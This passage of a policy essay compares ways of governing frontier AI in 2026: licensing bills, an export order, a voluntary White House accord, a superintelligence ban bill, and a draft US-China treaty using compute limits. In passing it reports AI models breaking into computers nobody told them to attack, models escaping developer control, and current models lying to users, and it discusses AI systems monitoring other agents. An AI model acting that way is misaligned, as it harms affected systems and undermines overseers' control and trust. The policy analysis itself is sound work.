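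MAGIC would ban private development above the limit and absorb the work, and presumably many of the researchers, into a public body. Britain did something similar with the Royal Niger Company's constabulary, and Russia with Wagner's men in Africa.

In both cases, though, the state built up its own force before the private one left. MAGIC's sponsors would start with national bans and set up the laboratory afterwards. That order would have been reckless on the Niger, where French troops were advancing. It makes more sense for people who want AI development to pause, provided that the other leading states pause too. That would take a kind of treaty that states have so far negotiated only for other weapons.

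Intelsat for AGI would take over less, because private companies would still build the models. But it would own the models and decide how to use them, and companies outside it could no longer freely train the largest ones. The United States imposed similar limits on AT&T before the company had a global satellite network. AI companies already have models, customers and shareholders, so they would probably demand compensation on the scale of a nationalization.

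A government could avoid that bill by starting with a public competitor and deciding later what to do about the companies. Until then, however, it would have added another developer to the race.

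## Licensing frontier AI developers and their models

Licensing leaves the companies in business with the same staff and shareholders. The government owes nobody compensation and does not have to train its own model. But it has to judge which models are safe, and that may be the hardest job.

Many of the American proposals that people call licensing would actually let the government stop a model. A license makes a developer wait for officials to approve, whereas a power to stop lets it go ahead unless they object. The difference matters most when officials do nothing, perhaps because they are short of staff or cannot agree. A model that needs a license then stays in the laboratory, while one that doesn't goes on sale. The South African and Swiss rules for military contractors differ in much the same way.

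A license also makes the developer show that its model is safe, whereas under a stop power the government has to show that the model is dangerous, and much of the evidence will be on the developer's computers. But harmless models have to wait for a license too. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, the scale of harm that the current bills are meant to prevent.

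### The export order of June 2026

The US government has used a licensing power against frontier models once. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required an export license for any foreign national to access Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials believed that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The order relied on export controls that Commerce administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under these rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even if both people are in the United States.

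Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, Americans included. An online service cannot easily check the nationality of each user, which is probably why. The order's wording would also have covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

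Formally this was a license, but it worked as a stop order because people were already using the models. It was also an odd way to address the danger officials had in mind, because export law separates foreigners from Americans, and an American criminal could have bypassed the same safeguards. Americans lost access only because Anthropic withdrew the models completely.

Critics complained that the government had published no reasons. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited, but outsiders could not tell who was right without the government's evidence. Other developers could not learn from the case either, because they did not know which weakness had been serious enough to take a model off the market.

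### Four proposals for permanent rules

The closest thing to a true license is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The Energy Department would test models trained with more than 10^26 calculations (a hundred trillion trillion), and nobody could deploy such a model without taking part in the program. Violators would owe at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no passing mark, so a developer could cooperate fully, do badly in the tests and still argue that it was free to sell the model. The bill would also have officials study "potential nationalization".

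The main bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four others on July 23, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. Its duties grow with the size of the company, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*:

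- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, or started to, must publish a report on each new model by the time it is released. It must also report serious safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year.
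- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire an "independent verification organization" to keep checking whether its precautions are adequate.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), only verification organizations would need a license. A new under secretary of commerce would grant licenses only to applicants that are independent of the AI industry and have an adequate plan for checking models. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to be badly protected, unless the verifier showed that it had found the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer ignored.

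Verifiers would judge whether a developer has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the risk that remains. This safety standard is surprisingly loose, because it allows more risk when the expected benefits are larger. A model expected to cure several diseases could pass with a chance of disaster that would be unacceptable for a video game.

The bill gives the commerce secretary a separate power to stop a model, including one that a company uses only internally. The secretary would have to find an imminent risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violators could face up to ten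 years in prison.

Nobody else in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent another order like the one in June if officials justified it by such a risk. But export controls would still be available for lesser dangers, so an official who wanted to avoid the bill's hearings and written findings could describe the danger as less serious.

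Anthropic's own draft bill would make a model harder to stop. Politico published the text on October 16, 2026, while the company was showing it to members of Congress. The bill's numerical threshold is nearly the same as the FRONTIER Act's, but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model, and no other agency could act.

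Outside evaluators would have to register with Commerce but would not need a license. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators could certify themselves. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

OpenAI had published its plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), four months earlier, ten days before the export order. The plan would require a government evaluation of the most capable models before their public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would evaluate the models and recommend precautions, but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

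| Proposal | Who needs permission | Who checks | Who can halt a model | Threshold | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Developers, who must join the testing program before deployment | Energy Department | Nobody by special order, but deployment outside the program is illegal | More than 10^26 calculations | No special procedure |
| FRONTIER Act | Verifiers only | Licensed verifiers | The commerce secretary | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Hearing at Commerce, then federal court |
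| Anthropic's draft | Nobody, but evaluators must register | Registered evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Nearly the same harm, but from three causes only | A judge decides before the model stops |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody, but the most capable models need a test before release | CAISI and outside assessors | Nobody | High capability triggers the test | None needed, since nobody can block a release |

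OpenAI's proposal gives the government the weakest powers in the table, but unlike the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, it has the government see a model before the public does. An adverse finding would embarrass a company that released the model anyway, and a court might later hold the finding against it. Still, developers would have a reason to want CAISI to stay slow and understaffed.

### One dangerous model under two of the bills

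Suppose a large American developer is already selling a model. On March 1 its verifier finds that users can get the model to attack hospital computers, and that people could die within days.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier must warn the commerce secretary within 72 hours, by March 4. The secretary can issue a provisional order the same day, without hearing the company first if there is no time. The model goes offline as soon as the company receives the order. The company has until March 14 to request a hearing, and the department must hold it and decide within 30 days, by April 13 at the latest. At the hearing, the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

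The provisional order expires on April 18. To keep the model offline after that, the secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. The final order lasts 90 days, until mid-July, and the secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. Once the final order is issued, the company can challenge it in the federal court in Washington, D.C., but filing a lawsuit does not bring the model back online. Before then, courts can review the suspension only if the company claims that the law itself violates the Constitution.

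Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator also has 72 hours to report the danger. Commerce then has to agree that the risk is imminent and persuade a judge, and people can keep using the model in the meantime. The court order may not take long, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency. But a judge who finds the evidence too technical may want to hear from experts first, which would make the hospitals wait longer.

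If the model excelled at helping people make nerve gas instead of at hacking, the secretary could still act under the FRONTIER Act, which covers chemical weapons. Anthropic's draft, as press reports describe it, covers biological weapons but not chemical ones, so Commerce might have no grounds to act under it unless the model had also escaped its developer's control.

The government's evidence could also be wrong, perhaps because the verifier misread a test or the secretary dislikes the company. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company bears the risk of a mistake, because it could lose its main product for more than six weeks before any ordinary court case. Under Anthropic's draft, the public bears that risk, because the company would lose nothing until a judge had looked at the evidence.

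Anthropic has experienced that risk. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Washington forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi suspects that the company now worries more about enforcement against itself than about weak enforcement against everyone. Thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a defence of the draft by Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that the Commerce Department should be able to get a court to block a dangerous model.

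Neither bill requires a developer to get a verifier's approval before releasing a model. If the verifier had needed another month to find the weakness, the model would have been on sale for that month. A license required before release would prevent this, but only if the tests were good enough to find the weakness.

### The White House accord

While Congress argued, the White House chose self-regulation. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning these promises into binding rules.

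The president described the accord as "morally binding". At a Senate hearing the next day, Blumenthal replied that companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

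The Justice Department announced its own task force in November. It will coordinate investigations and prosecutions that involve AI, and advise on rules that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to the founding memorandum quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Neither body issues licenses. The Justice Department's unit is mainly concerned with the misuse of AI by fraudsters, foreign governments and criminal groups, which is a different problem from a company losing control of its own model.

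The accord acquired deadlines on December 3, when officials met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce how it will keep its models from entering other computer systems in unexpected ways.
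- By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

These steps are sensible, though one might have expected companies worth more than a trillion dollars to have taken them already. The concern about models entering other systems is clearly a response to the summer's incidents. The companies face no penalty for missing the announced deadlines, and each chooses its own auditor.

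The accord resembles the code of conduct for private security companies, but those companies can lose customers if they ignore their code. The US government buys a lot of AI and could likewise make compliance with the accord a condition of its contracts. OpenAI's blueprint similarly suggests banning federal agencies from using frontier models that have not gone through a recognized safety evaluation.

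### The bills as the Congress ends

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for the House Energy and Commerce Committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing AI agents (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill was still waiting in the committee on September 17. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped then for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote of the full House in December, as part of a larger package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

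In the Senate, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders in mid-September for a vote on their bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But the majority leader, John Thune, was working on his own bill with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate's bipartisan talks had stalled by September 29, and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

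Even narrower bills failed. Senator John Kennedy's bill would have required advanced AI models to have a "kill switch" controlled by the companies themselves. He asked the Senate to advance it without a vote, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that checks prescriptions (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Two weeks later, another Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

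Anthropic's text was still an early private draft in November, according to Baker Botts, and OpenAI's blueprint was never a bill. The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill will lapse in January unless both chambers pass them first. Congress would have to move very quickly to do that, since both bills were left pending through the autumn.

The election may change the FRONTIER Act's terms more than its chances of becoming law. The bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on developers about transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which would affect laws in California, New York and Illinois. Democrats have mostly resisted such limits on states, and they have less reason to accept them after winning both chambers in November. Trahan will be in the majority and could reintroduce the bill without that part, but she would then lose the support of some of the Republicans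 and companies that want one national rule, and she would still need the president's signature.

Trump dismissed the industry's calls for regulation in September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them.

### Capture by the companies

The obvious answer to Trump's question is that companies usually ask for rules that suit them. Two of the four proposals come from companies that the rules would govern. Hawley rejects any role for AI companies in writing the regulations, as well as the antitrust exemption that some executives want, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

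A license could protect the largest companies from newcomers who cannot afford lawyers and safety staff. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem because its most expensive duties apply only to companies with billions in revenue. Anthropic's framework has lower thresholds, $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, but few startups would reach those either.

The exemption for small developers could cover dangerous models, because a model can be dangerous even if its developer has little revenue. Models trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations will also become more capable as training methods improve. The under secretary could not respond by lowering the computing limit, because the FRONTIER Act allows the office only to raise it. The plan for a single international laboratory, MAGIC, would lower its limit over time to account for better training methods.

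Companies might also capture their inspectors. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, warns in Stanciuc that without licenses, evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. This seems right, since a developer free to choose its evaluator has little reason to choose a strict one.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a lax verifier would lose its license. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of competing verifiers, argues that verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law. But a verifier's failure may not show until a model causes harm, which is too late for revocation to prevent that harm. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. An injured person would have to prove willful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence".

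Hawley would rather rely on lawsuits. He announced a bill that would make companies liable for AI agents they design recklessly, which he argues would make developers take more care. Liability needs no licensing office, and officials cannot weaken it by being too friendly with a company. It works well for harms like a crashed hospital computer, but less well for a disaster so large that the company could not pay for it. A government could use both, requiring licenses only for the few models that might cause such a disaster.

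### Political favoritism

Officials could also withhold licenses from companies they dislike. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that this danger is real, and in June the same administration took two of the company's models off the market without publishing its reasons.

Bullock thinks Anthropic's draft is too weak, but he concedes that the risk of abuse is a fair reason for its weakness. In remarks thezvi quotes, he calls the emergency shutdown and rulemaking powers "the easiest provisions" for a hostile president to abuse.

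The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to explain the danger in writing, tell Congress within three days, give the company a hearing and publish any final order with secret details removed. None of this happened openly in June. But a provisional order could last 45 days, and the June suspension lasted 19, so a secretary could do as much damage as the June order did before any of the stronger protections applied. A better rule might let the secretary act at once but require a judge to confirm the order within a week. This would keep the FRONTIER Act's speed and most of the protection in Anthropic's draft.

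Officials can also favor a company by doing nothing. Both proposals would let Commerce ignore an evaluator's warning, and Anthropic's draft would stop any other federal agency from intervening. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to report every emergency order to Congress, but its emergency provisions do not require reporting warnings that led to no order. This matters because the companies have worked hard to please the president. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) mentions their donations to his White House ballroom and their need for government contracts.

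### Dependence on the companies

The State Department kept Blackwater in Iraq after Nisour Square because it needed the guards, and a government that needs an AI model may be just as reluctant to suspend it. The June order is evidence against this, because it covered Mythos 5 even though the NSA was reportedly using Mythos around that time.

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could also stop short of a shutdown and apply only to certain users or uses. The secretary could keep a model from the public while letting hospitals and power companies use it to find their own weaknesses. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so agencies could keep using a model after the public had lost access.

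That exemption makes a suspension easier for the government to bear, but if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, the model is hardly less dangerous when the NSA uses it. Exempt agencies would also have less reason to insist that the developer fix the problem.

The government's dependence on developers would be harder to manage if one company moved far ahead of the others. A secretary who had to choose between a dangerous model and a much weaker one would be under great pressure not to act against the dangerous one.

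### How well licensing fits

Frontier AI shares some of the conditions that led governments to license military contractors. The government needs the companies and has nothing to replace them with, but because there are several, it can punish one and still rely on the others. Licensing is also the cheapest option, at least compared with buying two companies for about $3 trillion.

AI developers could also be easier to inspect than military contractors, since officials can run the same tests on a model many times, whereas they could not replay the classes MPRI taught in Croatia. But officials need the capacity to run those tests, and OpenAI in effect admits that CAISI is not ready. It proposes expanding the office's funding, hiring powers and access to classified computers before making evaluations compulsory.

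Tests before release will not catch everything either. At the Senate hearing in September, Chris Painter, the president of METR, said that AI agents now do so much so quickly that people often cannot supervise them in detail. Companies use other AI systems to monitor the agents. An inspector at such a company would mostly be checking how well one AI system monitors another.

Privateering had a better arrangement, in which a prize court reviewed each capture before the captain could sell it, so he could not profit from a mistake. A required test before release would do the same for AI, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and OpenAI's blueprint both include one. The bill sets no passing mark and the blueprint includes no veto, but Congress could add either more easily than it could build a testing program from nothing.

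Timing matters most for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded one, an order to withdraw it comes too late, so the government has real control only if developers need permission before release.

American licensing would also have limited reach abroad. The US government can fine a Chinese developer that does business in the United States, but it cannot inspect a data center in China, and Americans could still download any model weights the developer publishes. If American rules greatly delayed the best American models, more customers might switch to foreign ones.

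Finally, licensing a dangerous activity makes sense only if the right conditions would make it acceptable. This was true of guards and military trainers, most of whom did useful work. It may also be true of AI models that can hack computers or help biologists, because developers can restrict who uses them. If nobody could say what would make a more powerful model safe, an honest licensing office would have to refuse every application, which would amount to a ban.

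## Banning AI systems above a set capability

A legislature can also write such a ban into law. One decision then covers every developer, whereas a licensing office judges one company or model at a time.

### What a capability ban forbids

A capability ban forbids a system because of what it can do, even if nobody has used it that way, whereas a ban on a use leaves the system legal and punishes people who misuse it. Press reports on an American bill of September 2026 mix the two up. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes a prohibition on using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, while Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on AI systems with the capacity to help design them. Under the first rule, a company could sell a model able to design a deadly virus, and only a customer who asked it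 to do so would break the law. The second rule would forbid the company from having the model.

A use ban works if the danger comes from users. It helps much less against a model that breaks into computers nobody told it to attack, as several did in 2026, because there is no user to punish.

A pause is temporary and usually ends once the government has taken some action. For example, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI, according to the text on the U.S. Congress website. A capability ban may also have an end condition, so the two can be hard to tell apart. But a ban normally stays in place until somebody shows that the activity has become safe, which may never happen.

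A ban can also bind companies while leaving governments free to do what it prohibits. The Declaration of Paris, for example, ended privateering but let navies go on capturing merchant ships.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a capability ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The one-sentence statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which its introduction describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and there was "strong public buy-in".

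The signatories include Prince Harry and Meghan, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates among them and calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. More than 71,000 people have now signed.

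The ban could end only if both conditions were met, so voters could keep it in place even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. The statement doesn't say who would decide that a consensus exists, what the threshold would be, who would enforce the ban or whether armies would have to obey it. This vagueness probably made it easier for people who agree on little else to sign.

*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, cites the organizers' own polling, in which 64 percent agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. People may agree with the statement without having thought about the downsides. Recent votes against data centers are also a weak guide to public support for a ban. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that voters passed about 33 local measures against data centers in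 November 2026, but mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

### A draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, have outlined one version of such a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of the executive council governing the agreement and could admit others later.

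The draft sorts training runs by the number of calculations they use:

- Above 10^24 (a trillion trillion), nobody may train a model. MAGIC, the plan for a single world laboratory, uses the same limit for everyone outside the laboratory.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train without permission.

This ceiling is low enough to rule out training models like some that anyone can already download. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Under the ban, people could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

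To enforce the limits, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored data centers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. New chips would be easier to track, because few companies make them and the coalition could follow each one from the factory. To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblower tips, spying and inspections of suspected sites.

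Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. They would check whether a data center was running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. For medium-sized training runs, they would also check that the developer used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of these checks, so that fewer inspectors would need to visit.

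The draft would also ban research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the checks. It would allow work on specialized systems such as self-driving cars. Governments would verify the research ban by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work.

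States that stayed out would first get offers of security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If they still refused, members would stop selling them AI chips and chipmaking machines, and could impose sanctions. If a country went on to build superintelligence, members could also "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, wording broad enough to include sabotage or a military attack.

The ban might last for decades. Before lifting it, governments would want to see researchers successfully solve problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) over several years. They might also want better protection against misuse and a single AI project under global monitoring. These conditions are more specific than the statement's, but someone would still have to judge whether alignment methods would work on systems more capable than any tested so far.

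### Why drafters count calculations

Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how many calculations it will take, and an inspector can estimate the number from the chips and the hours they run. Nobody can test the model's abilities until it is finished, and by then someone may have copied the weights.

The same amount of computing produces a better model every year, as researchers find more efficient training methods. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of calculations needed to reach a given ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. Suppose the law forbids training runs above 10^25 calculations, and a model able to cripple a country's power grid would take 2.7 × 10^26 today. If the trend continued, a developer could legally train that model in three years.

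| Years from now | Calculations needed for the same model | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 27 times the limit |
| 1 | 9 × 10^25 | 9 times |
| 2 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 times |
| 3 | 10^25 | At the limit |

After three years, a developer could legally train the model the law was meant to prevent. A limit ten times lower would delay this by only about two more years.

To keep up, regulators would have to cut the limit to a third of its level every year, along with the number of chips that people may keep outside monitored sites. The draft's allowance of sixteen chips would shrink to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

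Progress is also uneven. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Lowering the limit on a fixed schedule would not account for a jump like that, which is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as computing. A research ban should slow the gains shown in the table, though no one knows by how much.

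A limit on training also does not cover some of the computing that makes models capable. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers, which does not count as training.

American bills leave some room to change which systems they cover. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition of those systems, according to the text published by Congress. The main bill to ban superintelligence would have officials adjust its threshold every year.

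### The bill to ban superintelligence

That bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders introduced in the Senate on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the House the next day. It combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing requirement. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 calculations and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it.

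During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. Taken literally, this would stop a company from retraining a model to remove a dangerous ability, although the sponsors also want the new department to supervise such removals.

The permanent ban is harder to define. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's early September summary of their plan, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which some existing models arguably do already. The bill they introduced later that month covers AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity.

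The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Among these, Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This is a good objection, at least for deception, because Scher and colleagues, who favor a ban, also write that current models lie to users despite developers' best efforts to prevent it. A rule that every leading model already breaks would shut down the industry, unless officials chose which violations to ignore.

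Under the bill, violators could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors' summary calls a "corporate death penalty". Several employees of AI companies support the bill anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes an engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks the present course will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

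The bill did not leave committee in the autumn and faces the same January deadline as the others. After the November election, Representative Yassamin Ansari said a pause and a ban should top the Democrats' agenda "on day 1". President Trump would probably veto a new version, since he told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence." He also wants official documents to call all AI "super intelligence", which would make it awkward for his government to discuss a ban on superintelligence.

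Some heads of AI companies want to slow development without banning anything. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right." Pacing sets no fixed limit on capability, so the companies could still reach superintelligence, though later than they otherwise would.

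### Talks between Washington and Beijing

A ban in one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would have the new department and the State Department seek such an agreement.

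After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in charge.

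The AI incident channel planned by the US and China would not limit what either country may build. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents, but no comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that a warning might be triggered by an AI agent entering websites in the other country without permission. But each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. If they cannot agree on that, they are unlikely to agree to inspect each other's data centers.

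A modest start would still fit Scher and colleagues' plan, which begins with transparency and confidence-building and adds restrictions later. Representative Ro Khanna has asked for the next step, an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". The United States and China may also disagree about who should run an agreement. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Beijing wants a central role for the United Nations, while the draft treaty would give control to the two leading powers.

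### How the bargain differs from 1856

Britain proposed the ban on privateers from a strong position, because its navy could do the privateers' work. But the leading country would lose the most from an AI ban, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the disadvantages. China would give up less, and countries without a frontier developer would give up very little, at least in the short run.

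The United States would therefore have to value the ban mainly for the disaster it would prevent. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade any government. A president who believed that figure would probably agree, since extinction would erase any benefit of leading the race. But Trump told reporters and diplomats in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He disagrees with Scher and colleagues more about the size of the danger than about the terms of a treaty, so better terms alone would not persuade him.

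The draft also offers smaller states rather little. In 1856 they got protection for their cargoes in return for giving up privateers, which most of them no longer used. Under the draft they would get access to AI infrastructure, much of which they can already buy, and greater safety if the ban worked.

They could also repeat the American complaint of 1856 that the ban on privateering left the strongest power its best weapons. The United States and China would keep the powerful models they had already trained, while a country like France or India could never lawfully train its own. A modern version of the Marcy amendment might require the two countries to share those models or switch them off. The draft requires neither, because it is meant to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

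A holdout could do more damage alone than a privateer could. Privateers depended on foreign ports, but a government that trained a powerful model could use it at home without selling anything. It could also start from an open-weight model, since these are only somewhat behind the best closed ones.

The supply of chips is the nearest equivalent to the ports. Very few countries can make advanced chips, and a country that refused to join the ban would find it hard to train a large model without them. But while a privateer had to return to port with every prize, the country could keep using the chips it already owned.

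The Declaration of Paris could also work without every country, and its ban survived although the United States never joined. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so their treaty would fail if even one country kept going. They estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their treaty would therefore need sanctions and possibly force, which the powers of 1856 never had to use against a holdout.

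### Could inspectors catch a violator?

One argument that a ban could be verified is that frontier models need thousands of advanced chips, which are expensive and made by only a few companies. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 useful calculations a second during training, so a secret run of 10^26 calculations would take about 3,200 chips a full year. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $100 million. They would also need a building, a large supply of electricity and a staff, any of which might reveal the project.

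Inspectors would not have to catch every violation, because a government that thought it had a fair chance of being caught might decide against cheating. The United States and China would each use their own intelligence services, so neither would have to trust the other's word or an international agency.

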